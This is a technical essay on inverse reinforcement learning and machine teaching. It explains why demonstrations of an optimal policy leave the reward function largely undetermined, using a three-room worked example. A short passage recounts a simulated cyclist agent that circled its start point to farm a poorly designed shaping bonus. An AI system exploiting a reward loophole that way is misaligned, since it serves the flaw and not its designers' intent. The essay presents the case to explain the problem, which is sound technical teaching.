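# Why matching the optimal policy does not teach the true reward function

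## The teacher, the learner and what each could aim for

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from a record of their behaviour. It represents what they want as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation. IRL assumes that the person acts to collect as much reward as possible over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes down the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell (2000) brought the inverse problem into machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had already worked on a closely related problem for years, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two literatures together in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both fields face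 the problem that many reward functions, usually infinitely many, explain the same behaviour equally well.

Suppose a teacher knows the right reward function, wants a learner to have it, and can choose the demonstrations carefully. If the teacher can show only optimal behaviour, the learner mostly fails to learn the reward, even though it may end up acting perfectly well. This is more surprising than a scientist failing to infer the reward by observing from outside, which is an ordinary limit on what can be learned from data.

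### Environments, policies and rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the situations an agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The states, actions and transition probabilities together make up the environment, or the dynamics, and in IRL it helps to keep the reward separate from them. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the state "a sufficient summary of the past".

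The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives a second interpretation that is often easier to remember, in which the process has a 1 − γ chance at every step of ending permanently and giving no further reward.

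A policy, π, fixes which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each one. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards that the agent collects by following it. The value of a state, V(s), is the same sum counted from that state onwards. The Q-value of an action scores a single choice. It is what the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s now and follows the policy afterwards:

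Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

An optimal policy achieves the highest return of any policy, and in each state it picks an action with the highest Q-value. Every finite MDP with discounting has at least one optimal policy that never randomises.

In a small invented example, an agent begins in a start state that gives no reward. Three doors lead to rooms A, B and C, and the agent stays in whichever room it enters. The reward per step is 1 in room A, 0.5 in room B and 0 in room C. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in room A collects a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. On the second reading of the discount factor, the process has a one in ten chance of stopping at each step, so the agent receives the reward ten times on average. Room A is one step away from the start state, so the door to it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

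| Door | Reward per step in the room | Value of the room | Q-value of the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimal policy takes door A.

Much of the theory assumes that the reward function is linear in features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, φ(s) is the list of a state's features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s). The weights w then fully describe what the agent wants. Any reward on states can be written this way by using one feature for every state. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) still takes linear rewards as the standard case.

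Because the reward is linear in the features, the return of a policy π is w·μ(π), where w is the vector of reward weights and μ(π) is the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted sum of each feature. The feature counts depend on the policy and the environment, but the weights do not. In the three-room example, take one feature per room, "the agent is in A" and likewise for B and C, so that the true weights are w* = (1, 0.5, 0). The policy that takes door A has feature counts (9, 0, 0) and a return of 9. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between doors A and B has feature counts (4.5, 4.5, 0) and a return of 4.5 + 2.25 = 6.75.

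### Why anyone wants the reward

The obvious alternative to IRL is to copy the demonstrator. Behaviour cloning does this by training a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It is simple and often works. Its best-known weakness is that small errors accumulate. A slightly wrong action leads to a state that the demonstrator never visited, where the copied policy is worse, so the agent drifts further from the demonstrator's behaviour.

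*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the case for learning a reward with a robot that has to cross a city quickly, given an expert's example routes. A cloned policy learns rules such as "turn right at this intersection", which are useless at an intersection the expert never reached. A learner that infers a reward could find that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, then plan a good route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

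Ng and Russell, quoted in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), claimed that a reward defines a task more briefly than a policy does, holds up better and is more "transferable". They presented this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning, and it is best read as one. The usual argument for it, given by Arora and Doshi in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is that even a modest shift in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, while what the agent wants stays the same. In the three rooms, if someone bricks up door A, a learner that holds the true reward goes to B, while one that has only copied "take door A" is stuck.

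The economists' case is similar. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and because the rate has hardly varied, past data don't directly show what cutting it would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the old tax, then computed what those owners would do under different ones. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. This prediction is reliable only if the inferred preferences are correct.

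IRL also works at scale. Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, which Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of IRL. Using this reward function to recommend routes improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

People use IRL for different purposes. Some want a machine that does the job as well as the demonstrator. Others want the reward itself, either to study the demonstrator or to use the reward in a new setting. Villin and colleagues are cautious about reusing the reward. They write that it can "in principle" transfer to dynamics the learner has not seen, but that IRL remains ill-posed, meaning that the demonstrations do not determine which reward is the right one. Both purposes are called "learning", so a teacher has to decide which of them counts as success.

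### Teaching as an optimisation problem

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose data for a learner when the teacher already knows what the learner should learn. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with a learner that must locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Numbers below the threshold are negative, and the rest are positive. If the learner receives random labelled numbers, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them, because n examples leave a gap of about 1/n around the threshold. If it can choose which numbers to have labelled, it needs about ten, because it can halve the remaining interval each time. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above, however small the tolerance is.

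Often the teacher cannot give the learner the answer directly. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can sort rocks correctly but cannot transfer the boundary between the categories into a student's head, and so picks informative samples to show the student instead. In other cases the teacher knows exactly what the right behaviour is but cannot write it down as parameters, like most people who can drive.

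The teacher's choice also depends on how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues compare teaching to sending a coded message, where the teacher encodes the target as a data set and the learning algorithm decodes it. For example, a learner fitting a straight line through the origin needs only one point on the line if it uses ordinary least squares. If it uses ridge regression, a variant that pulls estimates towards zero, the same point gives a slope that is too shallow, so the teacher has to place the point somewhat off the line to compensate.

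In its constrained form, the teacher's problem reads:

minimise TeachingCost(D)

subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ is what the learner infers from D

D is the teaching set. Its cost is often just the number of examples, though some may be harder to produce or learn from. Teaching risk measures how dissatisfied the teacher is with what the learner has learned, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the teacher will accept. The teacher can instead minimise the risk within a fixed budget. The constrained form is still used for teaching rewards. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to choose both environments and feedback, and evaluates the learned reward by how much it reduces performance.

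What follows depends on how teaching risk is defined. In the threshold task, the choice of definition doesn't matter. If the learner's threshold is off by 0.001, it mislabels one number in a thousand, so having nearly the right parameter is the same as making nearly the right decisions. These are separate conditions when the learner has to learn rewards and policies.

### Two versions of the problem

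Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this framework to IRL. Their teacher has a true reward function R* and follows a policy π* optimal for it. A demonstration consists of state-action pairs from that policy. The learner runs an IRL algorithm on the demonstrations, infers a reward function R̂ with weights ŵ, and adopts a policy π̂ optimal for R̂.

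Brown and Niekum reject the naive version of the teaching problem, which asks for the smallest set of demonstrations from which the learner recovers R* to within ε. They note that IRL is ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy. In the three rooms, a demonstration shows the agent take door A and stay in the room. Every reward function that gives A at least as much reward as B and C fits that demonstration, and repeating it a thousand times rules out none of them. The reward in room B could be 0.5, 0.05 or −20.

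In place of the distance between rewards they put policy loss, the return that the learner gives up, by the teacher's standards, when it acts on what it has inferred:

Loss(w*, ŵ) = w*·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂))

The first term, w*·μ(π*), is the return of the teacher's policy under the true reward, and the second, w*·μ(π̂), is the return of the learner's policy under the same reward. The learner's weights ŵ affect the loss only through the policy they lead to. The revised problem is to find the smallest set of demonstrations for which the policy loss is at most ε. In an early version of the paper, the loss was zero if the teacher's policy was optimal under the learned reward and infinite otherwise. Policy loss instead lets a teacher accept a learner whose return is slightly lower than the teacher's.

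In the three-room example, a learner who wrongly concludes that B is the best room walks through door B and has a policy loss of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. One who concludes that C is best loses all 9. One who thinks A and B pay the same, and tosses a coin, loses 2.25 on average, so a teacher with a tolerance of 3 would accept the coin-tosser and reject the other two. A learner who believes that A pays 1, B pays nothing and C pays 0.9 has the order of B and C backwards and is wrong about both payments, but still takes door A and so has a policy loss of zero.

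The idea of settling for good behaviour is older than machine teaching for IRL. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but that its policy will still perform close to the expert's as measured by that unknown reward. Gammelli and colleagues show why. If the weight vector has length at most 1, the returns of two policies can differ by no more than the distance between their feature counts. This holds for every such weight vector, including the true one, w*. A learner whose feature counts come within ε of the expert's is therefore within ε of the expert's return, even if it knows almost nothing about w*.

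A teacher could aim for a learner that has nearly the right reward function, or for one that loses little by acting on the reward function it has. In the three-room example, the first goal requires the learner to know roughly the rewards behind doors B and C as well, while the second requires only that it choose door A. What does each goal require in general, and which can a teacher achieve by demonstrating an optimal policy?

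## How many reward functions collapse into one policy

Even with the best possible data, which is the teacher's entire policy π, with its action in every state, and a full description of the environment, the learner can derive only a list of inequalities that the reward must satisfy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* derived these inequalities in 2000, and current work such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still starts from them.

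### Deriving the inequalities

A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. Take any state s, let a be the action that π chooses there, and let b be some other action. The agent could take a and go on following π, or it could take b once and follow π from then on. If taking b once is better, π is not optimal. If it is never better, in any state and for any b, then no longer series of departures helps either, which is a standard result of dynamic programming. So π is optimal if and only if

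Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b) for every state s and every action b.

Both Q-values include R(s), which cancels, so the inequality compares only the expected values of the next states. Let P_b be the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes action b, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Let P_π be the same table when the agent follows π, and let V be the list of state values under π. The condition is then (P_π − P_b)V ≥ 0, entry by entry.

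The values themselves depend on the reward in a simple way. A state's value is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, V = R + γP_πV, and solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives the theorem of Ng and Russell in the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use:

(P_π − P_b)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action b

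The learner knows everything that stands in front of R. Only R is unknown, and it enters linearly.

With rewards that are linear in features, the same condition is easier to read. Brown and Niekum write μ(s, b) for the feature counts that result from taking action b in state s and following π afterwards. The inequalities are then

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0,

so the chosen action's feature counts must score at least as well as those of every alternative, under whatever weights the teacher really has.

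In the three rooms, only the start state offers a choice. Door A leads to feature counts of (9, 0, 0), door B to (0, 9, 0) and door C to (0, 0, 9). The teacher takes door A, so 9w_A ≥ 9w_B and 9w_A ≥ 9w_C, or more simply

w_A ≥ w_B and w_A ≥ w_C.

That is everything the optimal policy reveals. Neither inequality compares B with C.

### The cone of rewards that fit

Each inequality keeps only the weight vectors on one side of a flat boundary through zero. The vectors that satisfy every inequality form a convex cone, so every positive multiple of a member is also in the cone, as is the sum of any two members. This cone is the feasible set, the set of all reward functions consistent with what the learner has observed. For a single policy and linear rewards, Brown and Niekum call it the behavioural equivalence class. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, describe the feasible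 set as the most common framework in theoretical work on IRL. They define it as the set of reward functions under which the expert's policy achieves the highest possible return.

The cone always contains every constant reward, including zero, because no policy can do better than π when every action earns the same reward.

The set of reward functions that fit the teacher's choice is also large. Suppose we draw the three room rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so watching the teacher take door A leaves a third of the possible reward functions. Within that third, B has a higher reward than C half the time, as it did before the demonstration.

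A richer environment gives more inequalities but the same kind of information. Brown and Niekum's example is a grid of six cells, one of them an exit, where the reward depends only on whether a cell is white or grey. Under the optimal policy, the agent walks around a grey cell on its way to the exit. The learner can infer from this that both colours have negative weights and that grey is bad enough, relative to white, to justify the detour. These constraints fix the signs of the two weights and limit their ratio, but they don't determine the size of either weight.

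The problem is older than IRL. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, considered the problem in Markov decision processes, and Cao and colleagues credit him with observing that it is ill-posed there even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell then named the difficulty "degeneracy".

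If the reward can depend on the action, a simple version of an example from Cao and colleagues sets it to 1 when the agent does what the demonstrator would do and 0 otherwise. In any environment, any deterministic policy is optimal under the reward function built from it this way. A learner that settles on this reward function satisfies every inequality but learns only the policy it was given, as behaviour cloning would.

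Infinitely many reward functions fit the same optimal policy. Some of the differences between them are as harmless as a choice of units, but others concern what a teacher would want the learner to know.

### Constants and units

Adding the same number c to the reward in every state adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. In the three rooms, that is 10c whichever door the agent takes, so the ranking of the doors stays the same. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking, just as counting in cents instead of dollars does. Amin and Singh prove that R and αR + c have the same optimal policies in every environment on the same states, for any positive α and any constant c.

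Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, which seems right. We can remove it by adopting a convention that standardises the rewards, subtracting the smallest from all of them and then dividing by the range, so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). For rewards on states, Amin and Singh show that two functions with different standardised forms have different optimal policies in at least one environment.

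No demonstration in any environment can rule out a constant reward, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may do anything, including what an agent that prefers room A would do. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would therefore misjudge some agents that do have preferences. Amin and Singh accept this limit and require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

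Standardising the rewards does little to help the learner in the three rooms. The true rewards for the start state and rooms A, B and C are (0, 1, 0.5, 0), which already run from 0 to 1. The rewards (0, 1, 0, 0.9) also run from 0 to 1 and fit the demonstration, but they give C a much higher reward than B. Amin and Singh call this remaining ambiguity experimental because it comes from the particular environment and policy that the learner observed.

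### Potential shaping

A stranger family of changes also leaves optimal policies alone. It needs a reward function that can pay for a move, R(s, a, s′), where s′ is the state in which the agent arrives. Assign to each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to the reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves, where the potential is any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this never changes which policies are optimal.

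In the three rooms, give the start state a potential of 0 and rooms A, B and C potentials of 10, 0 and −10. Walking through door A used to pay nothing. It now pays 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. A step spent in room A used to pay 1 and now pays 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The same arithmetic for the other rooms gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Payment at the door, before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
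| Payment at the door, after | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Payment per step in the room, before | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Payment per step in the room, after | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value of the door, before and after | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

Entering door C, for instance, now gives a reward of −9 and leads to a room with a value of 10, so the door's value is still −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. The agent still takes door A, and the differences in value between A and the other doors are unchanged. But anyone who inspected the new rewards inside the rooms would conclude that C is the best room and A the worst, which is the reverse of the truth.

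The trick works because all the potentials except the first cancel along any path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which the discount shrinks to γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀) wherever the agent goes. The value of each state and the Q-value of every action in it therefore fall by that state's potential. Since every action in a state loses the same amount, the best action there doesn't change.

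Adding a constant to every reward is the special case of potential-based shaping in which all states have the same potential. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to each reward.

Engineers first wanted shaping to help agents learn faster, but a carelessly chosen bonus can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides that share the paper's title, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and forgot to penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In Klassen's small model of the problem, each step has a reward of -1 and a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, so the agent can gain 1 repeatedly by stepping forward and back. If the bonus comes from a potential, stepping back subtracts the 3,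 and the loop totals -2, as it did without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any addition to the reward without this form makes some policy wrongly optimal in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the converse to cases where the designer already knows some facts about the dynamics.

The converse covers only additions that are safe in all environments, but a learner usually watches just one. IRL can therefore leave more undetermined than the potentials, the constant and the units. Cao and colleagues state explicitly that, for fixed dynamics, shaping does not generate all the rewards behind a given policy. For example, lowering the reward in room B from 0.5 to −20 widens the gap between doors A and B from 4.5 to 189 but leaves the gap between A and C at 9. No combination of shaping and scaling can do this, yet the teacher in the three rooms still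 takes door A.

### Averages, and places the agent never goes

When a reward depends on the state in which the agent arrives, only its average over the possible arrivals affects the choice of action. Suppose a fourth door led to A or C with equal probability. A reward function could add 2 for arriving in A through that door and subtract 2 for arriving in C, and the door's value would not change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) calls this S′-redistribution. The term also covers changes to the reward for moves that cannot happen. Door A always leads to room A, so a reward of a million for walking through door A and arriving in C has no effect on behaviour until someone changes the doors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that such ambiguities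 rule out any general guarantee that a learned reward will carry over to new dynamics.

For a similar reason, the optimal policy does not constrain rewards in unreachable states. If the building has a room D without a door, the reward there can be anything.

Rooms B and C are different because the agent could reach them but chooses not to. The learner is largely free to choose their rewards, as long as the doors don't become worth taking. For example, it can assign C a reward of 5 per step, which makes the room worth 50, if it also assigns going through door C a reward below −36. Otherwise, the door would be worth at least −36 + 0.9 × 50 = 9, as much as door A. Skalse and colleagues describe the rewards outside the visited states as effectively unconstrained apart from this kind of compensation.

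A demonstration also doesn't show what the policy does in unvisited states. If a corridor connected room B to room C, the teacher's full policy would specify whether to use it, giving the learner its first comparison of B with C. But a demonstration that begins in the start state goes through door A and never reaches the corridor. Lazzati and colleagues note that older definitions of the feasible set assume the learner knows the expert's policy in every state. Their definition drops that requirement.

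### Slack

Most of the ambiguity arises because the learner gets only an inequality. It finds out that door A is at least as good as door B, but not how much better A is.

An explicit recipe for the feasible set makes this visible. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a version of it for tasks with a fixed number of steps and credits an earlier explicit version to Metelli and colleagues (2021). For discounted tasks with rewards on states and actions it reads

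R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state) − slack(s, a)

V can be any set of numbers, one for each state. The slack is how much worse an action is than the expert's choice, so it must be zero for the actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. Every such choice of V and slack gives a feasible reward, and every feasible reward can be written this way. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) interprets the terms in V as reward shaping through the value function.

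For the true reward in the three rooms, the slack is 4.5 for door B and 9 for door C. These equal the policy losses of the learners who took those doors, because slack is the loss from departing from the optimal policy once. A demonstration of that policy shows which mistakes the teacher avoids, but not how large a loss each would cause.

Counting unknowns shows how little an optimal policy determines about the reward. The three rooms involve six payments, one for each door and one for staying in each room. The recipe also has six unknowns, four free values and two free slacks. In general, n states with k actions each give nk payments, and a deterministic policy leaves n free values and n(k − 1) free slacks, which also total nk. The learner can therefore still vary the reward in every direction, though only by a limited amount in some. Cao and colleagues do the same count for an expert who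 is only more likely to choose better actions, and find that just the n values remain free. This agrees with the theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) that such choices determine the reward up to a state-dependent potential.

Ties are an exception. Suppose the teacher takes door A on some days and door B on others, and the learner knows that both choices are optimal. Then w_A ≥ w_B and w_B ≥ w_A, so the two rewards are equal, whereas a clear preference would show only which reward is larger. Brown and Niekum point out that a tie confines the feasible weights to a space with one fewer dimension.

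Lazzati and colleagues report that when there are few states and the learner can query a simulator anywhere, the number of samples needed to learn the feasible set grows at most with the square of the number of states. But for large or continuous state spaces, they prove that no method can learn the set efficiently without further assumptions, even when rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

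### When the ambiguity matters

Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on how the learner will use the reward. Skalse and colleagues formalize this, starting with a data source f, which maps each reward function to the data the learner would see with unlimited observations. Here f(R) is the optimal policy for R. Two reward functions belong to the same group if they produce the same data. The learner can find out which group contains the true reward but can never narrow it down further.

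Now let g be a use of the reward, a rule that turns a reward function into whatever the learner needs to compute. Sort the reward functions again, putting two together if they give the same result. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data source if every group of the first sorting fits inside a single group of the second:

if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂

When this holds, the learner can pick any reward function that fits the data. Otherwise, at least one that fits perfectly gives the wrong answer.

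Here are three reward functions that all produce the same optimal policy in the three rooms, with four things that someone might want to compute from them:

| Rewards in A, B, C | Best door | Cost of taking B | Cost of taking C | Better of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 (true) | A | 4.5 | 9 | B |
| 1, 0, 0.9 | A | 9 | 0.9 | C |
| 1, −20, 0 | A | 189 | 9 | C |

Only the best door is the same in every row, so choosing a door is the only one of these uses that is safe.

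Anything a learner computes from an object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object itself. This follows almost immediately from the definition. The Q-values come from the reward, the optimal policy from the Q-values, and the trajectories from the policy, so no algorithm can recover at a later step information that was lost at an earlier one.

For optimal policies, Skalse and colleagues give the exact groups. Their theorem concerns a maximally supportive policy, one that takes every optimal action with some positive probability. It determines the reward up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ, with one number for each state, such that

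expected value of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. Ψ plays the part of a new value function. The inequality means that no action does better than Ψ allows, and the equality condition means that the actions which reach it are the same ones that were optimal before. The set of all optimal policies gives exactly the same information.

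The shaped reward from the earlier table passes this test with Ψ equal to 9 in the start state and 0, 5 and 10 in rooms A, B and C. Door A gives 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9, which meets the equality. Door B gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and door C gives −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, both below 9. Staying gives 0, 5 and 10 in the three rooms, which matches Ψ in each.

The theorem is slightly stricter than the Ng–Russell inequalities, and the difference affects behaviour. Room rewards of (1, 1, 0) satisfy w_A ≥ w_B, so they lie on the edge of the cone. They fail the test of Skalse and colleagues because they make door B optimal, which it is not under the true reward. A learner with these rewards might choose between A and B by coin toss and lose 2.25 on average. The zero reward is also on the edge, and a learner that holds it and picks a door at random loses 4.5 on average. The theorem excludes these cases by assuming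 that the teacher would have shown every optimal action, so the absence of door B from the demonstrations is evidence that it is not optimal. If the teacher instead picks one of several equally good actions and sticks to it, rewards on the edge fit the demonstrations perfectly, and a learner that holds one can still act badly.

The same theorem therefore describes both how ambiguous optimal behaviour is as data and how much ambiguity a learner can tolerate if it only has to behave optimally in the same environment. The two match exactly, because reward functions that produce the same optimal behaviour cannot be told apart from that behaviour, and a learner that only has to reproduce it does not need to tell them apart. Skalse and colleagues find that trajectories from optimal policies are more ambiguous than almost every other data source they study, and that a learner can produce such trajectories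 despite the ambiguity of almost every other source.

At the opposite extreme, the use requires the reward function itself. Two different reward functions never count as the same answer, so each is alone in its group, and only a data source that leaves no ambiguity is sufficient.

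## Why being within epsilon of the true reward is the wrong target

A teacher may not need the learner to hold exactly the right reward function. In the threshold task, coming within 0.001 of the right answer was good enough, and the matching goal here is a learner whose reward function lies within some small distance ε of R*. Brown and Niekum call this formulation naive because infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy. That reason is incomplete, because a learner who knew only that the reward in room B was between 0.4999 and 0.5001 would know it very well, even though that range contains infinitely many numbers. The distance between the fitting reward functions matters, and so does what the teacher gains by bringing the learner closer.

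The simplest distance is the Euclidean one. Square the error in each weight, add the squares and take the square root.

### Optimal demonstrations cannot get the learner there

The reward functions that fit an optimal policy form a cone, so if the weights w fit, then 10w and 1,000w fit too. Unless w is zero, large enough multiples of it are farther than ε from the true weights w*, however large ε is.

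This alone shows little, because the multiples differ only in their units, which a convention can fix. Suppose the learner in the three rooms knows that the start state gives no reward, that no room gives a negative reward and that the best room gives exactly 1. After seeing the teacher take door A, it knows that A gives 1. But B and C can each still give anything from 0 to 1, so the possible pairs of rewards fill a unit square. The true pair, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, is the midpoint of one edge, and less than 2% of the square lies within 0.1 of it. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is the centre of the square, 0.5 for both rooms, and it could still be 0.71 from the teacher's true rewards if they were at a corner.

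The same problem arises without any convention. The nearest point to w* = (1, 0.5, 0) at which door A stops being the only best choice is (0.75, 0.75, 0), at a distance of 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354. Every weight vector closer to w* than that has the same optimal policy, so it produces the same demonstrations. A teacher who aims for ε = 0.1 has no optimal demonstration that distinguishes (1, 0.5, 0) from (1, 0.7, 0). The distance grows with the gap between A and B, so the more strongly the teacher prefers A, the more room for error the demonstration leaves.

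The teacher and learner could avoid this problem by agreeing on a code in which repeating the demonstration fifty times means that B gives a reward of 0.50. But the learner would then get the value from the number of repetitions, and the behaviour itself would add nothing. A learner that infers rewards from the optimality inequalities ignores repetition.

### A distant reward can do no harm

A learner with the weights (100, 0, 0) is about 99 away from the true weights, but it takes door A and has a policy loss of zero.

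Most of that distance again comes from units, since dividing by 100 gives (1, 0, 0), which is only 0.5 from the truth. But even when the scale is fixed, weights can be far from the truth and lose no reward. The weights (1, 0, 0.9) follow the convention above and also lose no reward, though they are 1.03 from the truth and the farthest fitting weights are 1.12 away.

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) shows why large errors in a learned reward can be harmless. Suppose the learned reward is never higher than the true one, and that it puts the return of the expert's optimal policy within ε of its true value. A learner that optimises the learned reward then has a policy loss of at most ε. Because the learned reward never overestimates, the true return of the learner's policy is at least its learned return. Because the learner's policy is optimal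 for the learned reward, its learned return is at least that of the expert's policy, which is at least the expert's true return minus ε. The learner therefore needs to be accurate about what the expert does, but it can underestimate everything else by any amount. For example, a learner that is right about room A but badly underestimates B and C will avoid those two rooms, so it never discovers its error and behaves no worse because of it.

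Whether the learned reward needs to be close to the true one depends on the learner's purpose. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example much like the three rooms. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but an agent learns the order A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the worst option. So a small distance between the two rewards is unnecessary for acting well in the environment of the demonstrations. Someone who wants more than that has a reason to want a small distance, but optimal demonstrations still can't provide one.

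### A close reward can still choose wrongly

A learned reward close to the true one does limit the error in estimating a policy's value. Let ε now be the learner's largest error about the reward for any single step. For any fixed policy, the learner misjudges the first reward by at most ε, the second by at most γε after discounting, the third by at most γ²ε, and so on, so its total error about the policy's value is at most ε/(1 − γ). Current proofs still rely on this step. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) uses it in this form, and *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses a version for linear rewards, in which the error in the weights is multiplied by the greatest possible length of the feature vector.

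To get from there to policy loss, write the loss as a sum of three differences, where π* is the teacher's policy and π̂ the learner's:

policy loss = (true return of π* − learned return of π*)

+ (learned return of π* − learned return of π̂)

+ (learned return of π̂ − true return of π̂)

The first and last lines compare two returns of the same policy, so each is at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle line is at most zero, because π̂ is optimal for the learned reward. Therefore

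policy loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 20ε. With 0.99, the bound is 200ε, so a teacher who will accept a loss of 0.1 must require that no error exceed 0.0005.

Suppose the reward in room B is 0.95 instead of 0.5, so that the true weights are (1, 0.95, 0), and a learner estimates (0.96, 0.99, 0). Each error is 0.04 and the Euclidean distance is about 0.06, which is within a target of 0.1. This learner walks through door B and loses 9 − 8.55 = 0.45, while the bound on its loss is 0.8. Errors of just over 0.025 in each room would have led to the same loss with a bound of just over 0.5, so the bound is fairly tight. The learner with (100, 0, 0) still takes door A and loses nothing, even though its estimate is much farther from the true weights, so distance ranks the two learners in the wrong order.

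Still, I would not rely on this example alone. A loss of 0.45 is 5% of the available return, and the learner went wrong only because A and B were nearly equal.

The guarantee fails more badly when the rewards are small. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) points out that if you multiply any non-constant reward by a small enough number, the result and its negative will be as close as you like, yet rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, the original room rewards become (0.01, 0.005, 0) when measured in units a hundred times larger, and their negative, (−0.01, −0.005, 0), is only 0.02 away. A learner that has learned the negative takes door C and gets a true reward of 0, the lowest of the three.

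### EPIC: removing shaping and scale before measuring

One could object that the goal is fine and the problem is using Euclidean distance, which counts differences that cannot affect behaviour. The shaped version of the three rooms in the previous section, with rewards of 9, 0 and −9 at the doors, gives every policy the same return as the original. Yet the Euclidean distance between the two sets of six rewards is 12.8. A better measure would put the distance at zero.

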